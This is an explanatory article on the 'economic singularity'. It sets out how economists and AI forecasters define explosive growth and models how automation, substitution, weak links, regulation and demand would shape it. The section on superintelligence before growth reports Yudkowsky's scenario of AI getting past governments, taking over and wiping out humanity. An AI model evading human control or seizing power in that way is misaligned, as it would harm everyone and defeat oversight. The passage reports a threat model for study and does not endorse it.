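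A fully automated economy might grow at a steady or an accelerating rate. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* explains that when machines do all the work, output is proportional to the stock of machines. Building more machines of the same quality makes the economy grow at a constant rate, and the growth rate rises over time if the machines also get better.

### How economists took up the word

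Hanson was using "singularity" for economic growth by 1998. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) has the subtitle "What it takes to get explosive economic growth" and describes a world economy with two modes. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience limits investment, because they want a good return before they will put off spending. In the fast mode, the only limit is how much wealth the world has to invest.

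Ten years later, he made a historical argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he uses "singularity" to mean a jump from one growth rate to a far higher one. He estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, that farming communities then doubled about every 900 years, and that the doubling time of world output has fallen to about 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth became about 250 times as fast in the first jump and 60 times as fast in the second. Hanson writes that another such jump would make the economy double every week to every month. His figures give a slightly slower result, since dividing 15 years by 250 gives a doubling time of about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months.

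By Hanson's definition, the world has already been through at least two singularities, neither of which involved artificial intelligence. Two jumps are very little evidence for a pattern, and Hanson admits that the picture becomes more speculative further back. The pattern also doesn't predict dates well. The hunting economy doubled nine times before the next era began, and the farming economy seven times. The industrial economy had already doubled ten times by 2008, so the next jump might be overdue. But if he instead goes by animal brains, which doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, the next jump comes around 2075.

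The phrase "economic singularity" is now mostly associated with the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus. His 2017 paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, describes a future in which computing and AI cross some boundary, after which improvements spread through the economy ever faster and growth rises sharply. He thinks the outcome depends on how easily information can replace labour, energy and materials, because the economy "does not run on bits alone". In the published version of 2021, he sets the threshold for a singularity at growth of 20 percent a year. Steady growth of 6 percent would therefore be a productivity explosion but not an economic singularity.

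AI forecasters have also used economic growth to define what they are forecasting. Ajeya Cotra, known for her forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, defined "transformative AI" as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast (30 percent a year instead of 3, for example) if people used it wherever it was profitable. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* goes further, stating that if world output were sure to grow at about 3 percent a year until 2100, nobody could develop transformative AI this century. This doesn't quite follow under Cotra's definition, because such software could exist while growth stayed at 3 percent if governments banned it or companies were slow to adopt it.

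"Transformative" can also mean much less. Trammell and Korinek mention a forecast by the consulting firm Accenture that AI might have "a transformative effect on growth", meaning that growth rates in developed countries would double by 2035. In *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, Rinehart (2024) contrasts transformative growth with an explosion.

Company executives have also begun to use economic growth as a measure of AI progress. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's head, said in a February 2025 interview that the real benchmark for AI was whether the world economy grew at 10 percent, and he dismissed AI companies' own announcements of AGI. Elon Musk has predicted "double-digit" growth within 12 to 18 months and possibly "triple-digit" growth in about five years, according to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a blog post from the Foundation for American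 Innovation, a think tank.

| Benchmark | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person in the richest countries since 1900 | 2 percent | 35 years |
| Accenture's "transformative effect" | about 4 percent | 18 years |
| Nadella's benchmark | 10 percent | 7.3 years |
| Economic singularity | 20 percent | 3.8 years |
| Transformative AI in Cotra's sense | about 30 percent | 2.6 years |
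| "Triple-digit" growth | at least 100 percent | at most a year |
| Another jump as large as the Industrial Revolution | about 1,500 percent | 3 months |

Headline writers could call all but the first of these an AI growth boom. An economy growing at Accenture's rate would fall far short of Nordhaus's threshold, and one growing at Nordhaus's threshold would take almost four years to grow as much as Hanson's would in three months.

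### Whether the meaning has shifted

*Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?* (Pethokoukis, May 2026) defines the Singularity as a period of "utterly transformative economic growth" so fast that the intuitions of standard economics start to fail. Someone who had read only Vinge might conclude that the word's meaning has changed from runaway machine intelligence to runaway growth.

The dates don't fit that story very well. Hanson used the term in its economic sense only five years after Vinge's main paper. By 2013 that sense was common enough for Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, to warn readers not to confuse an intelligence explosion with a general economic or technological speed-up, which he said was "now often termed" a singularity. His example of such a speed-up was one of Hanson's models, in which computers running copies of human brains supply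 the economy's labour. Output in that model doubles within months, but no mind is smarter than the smartest living human.

The older sense of "singularity" is also still in use. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, who places the world in its "foothills". Neither claimed that the economy had taken off. Ord's work on intelligence explosions is also about AI capability, although he borrows many of his equations from economists. O'Neill and colleagues mention a "singularity" when they discuss AI that improves itself, and use a separate phrase for productivity.

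Since Hanson's 1998 paper, economists have made their sense of "singularity" easier to test. Nordhaus proposed measurable signs of an economic singularity, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks twelve such indicators every month. The word has gained this more exact use without losing the old one. Finding out which sense is more common requires counting how people have used the word over the years, because a few prominent quotations aren't enough to show it.

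Some writers also mix the two senses in a single text. Nordhaus defines his hypothesis by economic growth on his first page. Three pages later, he says the world reaches the singularity when computers achieve superintelligence and people no longer make any difference to economic performance. He supports this with Good's passage about the ultraintelligent machine. Pethokoukis defines the singularity by growth, then says it will be reached through AI systems that each help to build the next. Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* covers both AI that speeds up AI research and a world that quickly becomes much richer.

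In the summer of 2026, Musk said "we are in the Singularity," arguing that AI was already superhuman at many things. That isn't enough under the economic definition, because AI can be superhuman at many things while output grows at 2 or 3 percent a year.

### How the two explosions differ

| | Intelligence explosion | Productivity explosion |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | The ability of AI systems, above all at designing better ones | Output per hour of human work |
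| What drives it | AI doing AI research | AI and robots doing paid work of every kind |
| Where it happens | A few laboratories and their data centres | Most of the economy |
| What sets the pace | The time needed to build and test the next system | The time needed to adopt AI, build equipment and change rules |
| What would count against it | AI does nearly all AI research, yet progress slows down | AI does most kinds of work, yet productivity growth stays near its old rate |

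The two explosions differ in speed mainly because of delays. Yudkowsky illustrates how much delays matter with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron that splits an atom leads, on average, to k new neutrons that also split atoms. The reaction grows only if k is above 1, the same threshold as for the strength of a research loop. Fermi's reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons appear after a delay, when fragments of the split atoms break down. The immediate neutrons alone gave a k of 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction, so growth had to wait for the delayed ones. If the immediate neutrons alone had given k = 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

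Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, but the same distinction applies to AI and the economy. An AI system that rewrites its own software has a very short generation time, while an economy has to wait for new chip factories, retrained staff and new laws. Yudkowsky calls it "intelligence combustion" when the whole world economy drives progress and AI gradually raises the economy's growth rate. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson but notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. Intelligence combustion is close to a productivity explosion without an intelligence explosion.

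The delay between an AI system gaining an ability and that ability affecting the economy could shrink as AI improves if more capable systems are also easier to adopt, for instance because they can reorganise a company's work by themselves. Economic change could then start later than progress in the laboratory but happen more suddenly.

Because the two claims are about different things, the same evidence can count against one and not the other. Economists could learn little about an intelligence explosion from a decade of ordinary growth figures if AI had been confined to a few companies. A stall in AI research would not prevent a productivity explosion, since existing systems might already be good enough to do most jobs once connected to the right tools. Evidence can't refute either claim unless the claim includes a date, because supporters can always say the explosion hasn't happened yet.

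A prediction about economic growth is fairly easy to check if it comes with a date, but only a large change would be convincing. FAI's post fits a simple statistical model to American growth from late 2020 to 2025 and uses it to forecast 2026 and 2027. A single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10 percent would fall well outside the model's 99 percent prediction interval, but a quarter at 5 percent, which an OpenAI employee known as Roon had suggested for 2027, would fall inside it. The interval is rough because the model uses only about five years of data, which include the recovery from the pandemic. Even so, a few quarters of 5 percent growth wouldn't be enough to distinguish a new era from an ordinary boom.

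### Superintelligence before growth

Yudkowsky mainly expects an intelligence explosion with no economic boom before it. In a written discussion in 2021 with Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, he said that growth would stay at 5 percent a year until everybody died within seconds, and would never reach 3,000 percent. He attributed this partly to law and institutions. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves almost no time when approval takes months. Self-driving cars can't raise output if governments keep them off the roads. AI might therefore be unable to change the growth rate until it was powerful enough to get past governments, and by then it could also take over.

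Christiano expects to see more warning in the economy. He thinks world output will double over some four-year period, growing about 19 percent a year, before it doubles in a single year. He reasons that slightly weaker AI will come before extremely powerful AI and will already have most of the same effect on the economy.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether a system with nearly all the ability of a more capable one has nearly all its impact. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the chimpanzee, which he estimates has at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery but less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas AI companies try to make each system as useful as possible. This is a fair reply about products, but it doesn't help much with Yudkowsky's point about regulation, because a useful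 product has no effect on output while it waits for approval.

There is some historical support for the idea that power can shift before growth speeds up. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output only began to grow much faster in the nineteenth century. Someone tracking only output would have missed this major transfer of power. However, the conquests took generations, so they don't show that an AI system could do anything similar in a short time.

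In Yudkowsky's scenario, AI systems wipe out humanity, and measuring the economy afterwards would make little sense. Scott Alexander remarks in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that GDP would probably still work if someone could put a dollar value on whatever the AI systems then made for themselves. But GDP as economists define it records market transactions, and there would be no hours of human work to divide it by to calculate productivity. By the working definition, this future has an intelligence explosion but no productivity explosion, however much the machines build.

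In a much milder version, companies, governments and workers could need years to learn how to use superintelligent AI. Axios cautions that even a fast explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life. Growth would still come eventually, so only time would separate the two explosions.

### Human-level workers without superintelligence

Hanson's emulations are the opposite case. An emulation is a computer model of a person's brain, built from a scan detailed enough that the model behaves as the person would. Building one requires no theory of intelligence, and the emulation need not be smarter than the original person. The economic effect comes from copying the emulation. Hanson suggests in his essay for IEEE Spectrum that the first machine might cost many billions of dollars, the next copy millions, and the millionth copy a few thousand or less.

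Hanson gives three reasons why this would speed up growth, none of which depends on machines becoming more intelligent over time. Factories can make a machine worker much faster than parents and schools can raise and train a human one, which alone could double or quadruple growth rates. The price of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so the price of a worker would begin to fall at that speed too. Computers would also improve faster, because more people and machines would use them and work on them.

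A productivity explosion might be a disaster for people who live on their wages. Hanson expects the wealth of people who own land, or businesses that build or supply machines, to grow about as fast as the economy. If machines could do every job, wages would fall so low that most people couldn't live on them. Output per hour of human work would be enormous, partly because people would work so few hours. High labour productivity usually means that workers earn more, but in this case it would not.

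Brain emulation has progressed much less than machine learning since Hanson wrote, so his route looks less likely. But the economic argument applies to any software that could do most jobs about as well as a person and that companies could copy cheaply.

It is harder to say why such an economy would stop at human-level intelligence. Some of the copies would surely work on AI research, and Hanson allows that emulations could run faster than human brains. Yudkowsky complains that Hanson's model leaves out the possibility that machines would go on to invent smarter ones. A productivity explosion could last without an intelligence explosion only if extra researchers made little difference to AI, for example because the returns ratio is well below 1 or because they lack the computing power for experiments. Otherwise Hanson's economy would lead to superintelligence.

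### Both at once

The highest growth forecasts generally assume both explosions, with AGI and recursive self-improvement leading to explosive productivity growth. The low forecasts consider only models such as GPT-4 and assume that slow adoption and limited demand hold back the gains. O'Neill and colleagues find that GDP forecasts differ so widely mainly because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't.

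These accounts usually begin with AI speeding up AI research. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* starts with AI doing research that improves AI algorithms, and treats this as the first of several feedback loops that could lead to an entirely new economic order. Economic growth could also speed up AI research, because a richer economy can pay for more of the chips and power stations that AI companies need to train better models. A modest productivity boom could therefore help a research loop that was too weak to sustain itself, though the loop would then run only as fast as this infrastructure could be built.

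### Neither explosion

AI could also become very capable without causing either explosion. In 1965, Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer and economist, expected that within his own time computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but he predicted only a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated" rise in productivity. Nordhaus, who describes Simon's views, thinks the two predictions conflict, because productivity growth would probably speed up a great deal if computers could do everything. This objection is strong if machines are cheap and people are free to use them. Simon could still have been right if the machines were expensive or a few essential inputs stayed scarce.

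Yudkowsky describes an extreme version of this outcome, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle". The argument is that an AI system that puts work w into improving itself gains only log(w), and using that gain for further improvement raises the total to only log(w + log(w)). With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round gives 6.908 and the second 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In this scenario, companies could build a machine as capable as John von Neumann but wouldn't, because human workers cost less. The scenario now looks less plausible, since AI systems write most of the code at some AI companies, but the mathematical argument could still hold for later improvements.

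A future with neither explosion could be very good. AI could bring a one-time increase in output of 10 or even 100 percent over a decade or two. The FAI post predicts that the median American will see a modest rather than transformative improvement by about 2035, at least as measured by real GDP per person. Some of the benefit might not appear in GDP, because people pay little or nothing for many digital services. AI could even lower output if better games and entertainment led people to work less, although they might be happier with their lives.

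Kurzweil uses free services to explain why his predicted boom is missing from the statistics. He cites an estimate that Facebook earned about $8 billion in the United States in 2015, while the time Americans spent on it was worth about $230 billion at the minimum wage. The method is crude because an hour on Facebook may not be worth an hour's pay. But even if all $230 billion belonged in GDP, it would have added only a little over 1 percent to an economy of about $18 trillion. Free services could hide growth of 10 percent a year only if the country gained several new ones as valuable as Facebook every year, and more each year than the last.

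## How automation could make output accelerate, and what could stop it

A country can use some of its extra output to build more machines, but it can't build more workers. As machines become plentiful compared with the people who use them, each new machine adds less output than the last, so lasting growth has to come from better technology. If AI systems and robots could do people's jobs, companies could add labour by building more of them, and this limit on growth would weaken or disappear.

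Automation could make output accelerate in three main ways. Computers could do the work of employees, AI could take over research across the economy, and robots could build more robots and factories. In each case, the result depends on how easily machines can replace people.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing becomes 1 percent cheaper compared with labour, companies use about σ percent more computing per worker. If the price of computing halves while wages stay the same, companies with σ = 2 use four times as much computing per worker, so their spending on it doubles relative to wages. With σ = 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much, and their relative spending on computing falls by about 30 percent. At σ = 1, the dividing line, the split in spending doesn't change.

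A standard formula for output is

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is computing, L is labour and a is the weight on computing. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, and output grows without limit as K grows, even if L never changes. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so K^ρ shrinks towards zero as K grows, and output approaches a ceiling that depends on the amount of labour.

Consumers can also substitute one product for another, but Nordhaus shows that this isn't enough for a singularity. If people readily switch their spending to whatever gets cheaper, information products gradually take over the economy, and total growth rises towards the growth rate of the information sector but never exceeds it. Substitution in production is more powerful because the extra output can pay for more computing, which produces more output.

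Past estimates of σ for capital and labour don't favour an explosion. Nordhaus finds values close to 1 and says the data can't reliably show whether σ is above or below 1. Trammell and Korinek conclude that it isn't above 1 today, and a 2025 estimate by the economist Alwyn Young is about 0.4 to 0.5. But these estimates come from economies in which no machine could do a nurse's or a manager's whole job, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if some machines could.

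### Computers that replace workers

Nordhaus's model has a single product, which companies make with labour and "information capital". People consume part of the output and invest the rest in more information capital, whose quality improves at a steady rate. If σ is above 1, information capital receives a larger and larger share of all income as it becomes more plentiful. Output eventually becomes proportional to the amount of capital times its quality, and the growth rate approaches

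g = h + scA

where h is the yearly improvement in quality, s is the share of output that people invest, c is a constant and A is the quality of the capital. Since A grows exponentially, the growth rate does too. Output is finite at every date, so this is a Type I growth explosion and not a mathematical singularity.

To check whether this could happen only in the distant future, Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, σ = 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 percent a year. Growth passed 20 percent a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of income reached about 80 percent. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart.

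The acceleration takes this long because σ is only slightly above 1. If capital starts with a third of all income, the ratio of capital income to labour income has to rise eightfold, from 1/2 to 4, for capital's share to reach 80 percent. With σ = 1.25, effective capital per worker has to grow by a factor of 8^5, or about 33,000, to produce that rise. With σ = 2, it would have to grow by a factor of only 64.

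Wages also rise in the simulation, and by year 80 they are growing at 200 percent a year. Labour's share of income falls, but total income grows enough to outweigh this. With σ = 1.25 and constant labour, a thousandfold increase in output raises wages about 250-fold, while labour's share falls from two-thirds to about one-sixth.

Trammell and Korinek are less sure about wages. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, building more of them doesn't raise wages. Wages could even fall if better robots attract investment that would otherwise have paid for workers' equipment. In one example, if capital's share of income in ordinary production is a third, wages fall unless the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots. They also show that robots could replace workers without improving, because if wages keep rising while the cost of a robot stays the same,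 the robot eventually becomes cheaper.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* how cheap an AI worker would have to be to cause explosive growth, which they define as world output rising in a year to more than 30 percent above its previous peak. Their calculation leaves out technological progress, so all growth comes from investment in machines and AI workers. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if a system that does one person's work costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save. They put the cost at about $15,000, assuming the software is as efficient as a human brain and a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. At that cost, a savings rate of 20 percent, which is not unusual, would be enough.

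This result is sensitive to the cost of an AI worker. If that cost were ten times as high, the same savings rate would produce growth of about 6 percent. Nordhaus's figure for the brain is 10^18 operations per second, a thousand times higher, and with that figure and the same chip prices, this mechanism would add almost nothing to growth. Neither figure settles how much growth to expect, because useful software doesn't have to work like a brain and computing keeps getting cheaper.

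### Research across the whole economy

If AI takes over research in every field, technology improves faster, and the resulting richer economy can pay for more AI research. The strength of this loop depends on the returns ratio r. For AI software, most central estimates of r were above 1. For technology across the whole American economy, Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of only 0.32, which means doubling research effort eventually makes the economy about 25 percent more productive.

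Suppose machines do a share a of production and a share b of research, and that σ is exactly 1. If output rises by 1 percent, the country can afford 1 percent more machines in production, which raise output by a percent. It can also afford 1 percent more machines in research, which eventually raise output by another b × r percent. The total feedback is therefore

a + br

If this is below 1, each round of gains is smaller than the last. If it is above 1, the gains grow, and output in the model reaches infinity in finite time. Aghion, Jones and Jones derive an equivalent condition in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

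Today capital receives about a third of income in production and accounts for about 30 percent of research spending. With r = 0.32, the feedback in different cases is:

| | Production done by machines | Research done by machines | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly today | 33% | 30% | 0.43 |
| AI does all research | 33% | 100% | 0.65 |
| Machines do three-quarters of everything | 75% | 75% | 0.99 |
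| Machines do four-fifths of everything | 80% | 80% | 1.06 |
| Machines do everything | 100% | 100% | 1.32 |

Output could therefore explode before machines did everything, but automating research alone wouldn't be enough. Trammell and Korinek similarly find, from a wider range of models, that machines able to do all production work would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, while the effect of automating only research is ambiguous.

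In one example, Aghion and colleagues get infinite income in finite time from automated research alone. The example assumes that ideas get harder to find only slowly, which corresponds to an r above 1 for the whole economy. The economy-wide estimate of r is far below 1.

Even without a runaway loop, a huge amount of research done by AI could speed up technology for a while. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a roughly thousandfold increase in research effort would bring more than a century of technological progress in ten years. They expect AI to increase research effort by far more than that once it matches human researchers, because its total research capacity would keep growing very quickly.

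### Robots that build robots

Research produces designs, but somebody still has to build things. The simplest of Trammell and Korinek's models treats machines as perfect substitutes for workers:

Y = AK + BL

If the machines spend all their time building more machines, and each can build A copies a year, their number grows exponentially, or faster if A rises.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the real-world version an industrial explosion. Robots would dig up raw materials, make parts, assemble more robots, and build factories and power stations. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the explosion's speed in two ways, the first based on how long high-tech factories now take to build, which is about one to three years. If an automated factory could build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of factories were doing so at any time, the number of factories would grow by about 32 percent a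 year and double every two and a half years.

The other estimate starts from profits. A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works almost around the clock could do about five times the work of an employee on $50,000 a year. After $25,000 in running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months, so reinvesting the profits could double the number of robots twice a year. But this assumes that a robot's work keeps its value. As robots became plentiful, the price of their work would fall, leaving less profit to build more of them, so very fast growth might be hard to sustain.

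Even faster growth is physically possible, since fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week in good conditions, but this doesn't predict how fast factories will grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth to start more slowly, because people would have to help build the first advanced robots and robots still handle objects clumsily.

None of the three mechanisms requires AI that is smarter than people. AI workers only have to match human work at a low enough cost, AI researchers can be less brilliant than human ones if greater numbers make up for it, and factory robots need human dexterity more than exceptional intelligence. Smarter AI would probably make all three happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for instance, expect an intelligence explosion to solve the remaining problems of robot control.

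### Full automation without a singularity

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes AI that can do every kind of work, but his model does not produce a singularity. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, and he suggests it includes producing food and energy. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He gives crafts, hospitality and academic economics as possible examples.

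As computing becomes more abundant, it takes over all the bottleneck work, because growth would otherwise be held back. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's total computing, H is the computing it would take to do all the work that people do, and A is the output from one unit of computing. People still have jobs, because using a computer in place of a person has a cost. But wages can't rise above the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. If Q is 9 times H, labour receives 10 percent of income, and if Q is 99 times H, it receives 1 percent. Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than they were before AGI, but they stop rising with the economy.

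In the long run, output grows at the same rate as computing. If AI also does science, how fast technology improves depends on how fast computing grows. This can keep growth going even if the population shrinks, but it doesn't make output infinite.

Restrepo's model has no singularity partly because it takes the growth of computing as given. In Nordhaus's model, a richer economy builds more information capital, which makes it richer still. Restrepo doesn't include that feedback loop, so his result can't rule out a singularity where the loop is strong.

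Growth could still be extremely fast in Restrepo's economy. He says the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 percent a year. If output grew at that rate, it would pass Nordhaus's threshold for an economic singularity. But Q in Restrepo's model also includes the energy and machinery that AI needs for physical work, and those have grown much more slowly than chips have improved.

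### Weak links

The strongest objection to explosive growth is that some important tasks may remain hard to automate. Economists call these weak links, because output depends heavily on whatever remains scarce. Suppose AI makes a share s of all tasks free, so that the economy can have unlimited amounts of them. The other tasks still need people. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, output is

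Y = 1/(s/X + (1 − s)/Z)

where X is the amount of the tasks that AI does and Z is the amount of the others, both starting at 1. As X goes to infinity, output approaches Z/(1 − s). If Z stays at 1, making 80 percent of tasks free raises output at most fivefold, and making 95 percent free raises it at most twentyfold. Most of the increase comes early. With s at 80 percent, a tenfold increase in X already raises output 3.6-fold.

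The limit is higher if the people whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining ones, because Z then rises to 1/(1 − s):

| Share of tasks made free | Most that output can rise if nobody moves | Most that output can rise if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

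The last column assumes that anyone can learn any job. Real economies would probably start near the middle column and move towards the last one as people retrained.

Even with these limits, growth could be very rapid for a time. A twentyfold rise is growth of about 16 percent a year if it takes twenty years, but only about 3 percent a year if it takes a century.

The limit also moves as AI takes over more tasks. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, growth settles at a steady rate when machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who can move freely, growth is about 2 percent if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. At 10 percent a year, growth would be about 23 percent, if companies could build the machines fast enough. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines end up doing almost every task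 but receive only about a third of income, because the few tasks that still need people become so valuable.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the most detailed case that weak links will slow growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving but never taken over new tasks, American private business would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023. Automation was valuable mainly because it moved work from people, whose productivity rises slowly, to machines, whose productivity rises at least 3 percentage points a year faster.

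Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only after machines take over the last weak links. The paper is preliminary. To estimate which tasks machines took over in each year, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, an approach they call a "heroic measurement".

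According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), weak links are the main reason economists expect much less growth from AI than people in the AI industry do. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains will be slow to arrive.

AI capable of every task would leave no weak links, as people usually reply, but this doesn't show that such AI is near. An economist who expects a few essential tasks to remain unautomated for fifty years and an AI developer who expects AI to do every task within ten could both accept all the equations here.

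### What happens if labour doubles every year

In the draft *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham works through the case with no weak links. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He supposes that the United States starts with 100 million human-equivalent AGIs and that their number doubles every year. He says this would effectively double the labour force each year, so GDP would rise by a third each year.

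That figure is too low. With labour's share of income at two-thirds, doubling labour would raise GDP by 59 percent (2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59), even if capital stayed the same.

But the labour force wouldn't double in the early years, because the number of people wouldn't double. With the American labour force of 165 million that Erdil and Besiroglu use, and capital still fixed, growth would be:

| Year | AGIs (millions) | Total workers (millions) | Growth in output |
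|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 265 | |
| 1 | 200 | 365 | 24% |
| 2 | 400 | 565 | 34% |
| 3 | 800 | 965 | 43% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,765 | 50% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 3,365 | 54% |

Growth approaches 59 percent as AGIs come to outnumber people. So Cunningham's figure of a third is about right for the second year, although not for the reason he gives.

He adds that capital would grow too, so output would soon double about once a year. This would take longer than he implies. If total labour doubled every year, a fifth of output went into new capital, capital wore out at 5 percent a year, and a year's output started at 40 percent of the value of the capital stock, growth would start at about 60 percent a year, reach about 80 percent after five years and come close to 100 percent after ten. These rates are still far higher than any in economic history, so the corrections don't change his conclusion.

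The most important assumption is that the number of AGIs doubles every year. Cunningham bases the starting number on the supply of AI chips expected by 2030 and treats one chip as roughly one human worker. This might be right for office work, but in construction or nursing each AGI would also need a robot, and the number of chips is a poor guide to the number of robots.

### Land, energy and experiments

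An economy with unlimited labour would still need land, raw materials and energy. If nothing could replace these inputs, their scarcity would eventually stop growth. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a limit is close, because natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income and that share isn't clearly rising.

They also consider a milder limit, in which land is 5 percent of production and has an elasticity of substitution of 1 with everything else. Growth then stops accelerating and settles at the rate of technological progress divided by land's share of production. With technological progress of 1 percent a year, growth would be 20 percent. Before automation, the input that people can't accumulate is labour, which accounts for 67 percent of production, so the same technological progress produces growth of only 1.5 percent.

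MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that people now produce energy equal to about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and that solar panels on less than 2 percent of the world's oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times as much. With current panels, this would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, or three times all known and estimated undiscovered deposits. They argue that much more copper exists at low concentrations in the Earth's crust, and that better technology could use less of it or replace it. This is plausible over the long run, but if growth depends on new mining methods, it can go no faster than people or machines can develop those methods and open the mines.

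Nordhaus answers the energy objection by pointing to computing, where the energy needed for one calculation has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. He suggests that other inputs could shrink similarly. His argument is much more convincing for information than for heavy goods, because moving a tonne of gravel or melting a tonne of steel requires a minimum amount of energy, however good the design.

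Research also needs physical inputs. A drug trial takes time however clever its designers are, and AI research is limited by the computing power available for experiments. To account for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 70 percent in research, and give physical work and equipment the other 30 percent. Thinking then has to increase about 80-fold to make research ten times as fast, compared with about 22-fold if experiments didn't matter. They expect AI to increase it by far more than 80-fold.

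But their calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thinking and experiments. If it is 0.5 and the amount of experimental work stays the same, unlimited thinking can raise total research input only 3.3-fold. In their equation, research would then speed up only about 2.5-fold, so a century of progress would take about forty years rather than ten. Better experimental design or cheap automated laboratories could raise the limit, but adding AI researchers alone could not.

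### Slow adoption and regulation

Companies often take decades to adopt a new technology fully. Cunningham accepts this for the sake of argument and supposes that the economy closes half the gap between actual and potential output every 20 years, or about 3.5 percent of the gap each year. If potential output doubles every year, it is 32 times its starting level after five years. Closing even 3.5 percent of the gap then adds more than the original economy's entire output in one year.

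The full calculation supports him. Actual output would rise by only 1.5 percent in the first year but would reach 2.3 times its starting level after five years. In the long run it would be about one twenty-first of potential output, which would put it less than four and a half years behind. If potential output instead grows by 59 percent a year, actual output would be up by about half after five years and almost eightfold after ten.

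But assuming a constant half-life may be less cautious than it looks. If potential output is 32 times actual output, closing 3.5 percent of the gap in a year requires companies to double their production, with all the buildings, power lines and training that involves. Historical adoption rates come from technologies that never created such a gap. If companies can expand output by only, say, 15 percent a year, growth can't exceed that rate, however high potential output is.

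Regulation could also slow growth. Cunningham argues that the more powerful AI became, the more people would gain by getting around the rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if any country waived its permits and grew as fast as it could, it would soon have most of the world's industry. Both arguments have some force, but a strong incentive to remove a rule doesn't guarantee that a government will remove it. Countries have kept strict limits on building homes for decades despite large economic costs.

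Erdil and Besiroglu agree that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but they think this would probably require lasting cooperation between countries. They review nine objections and find that many include no numbers. Someone who argues that land will limit growth, for example, has to show that it will do so before growth reaches 30 percent a year. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but they caution against confidence in this estimate because they are applying economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

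### Limited demand

People may not want enough of what AI produces. Quiggin (2026) argues in *The singularity and the knife-edge* that the outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more people buy when the price falls. This elasticity has been close to 1 for decades, so rising use has roughly offset falling prices, and information technology's share of the economy has stayed about the same.

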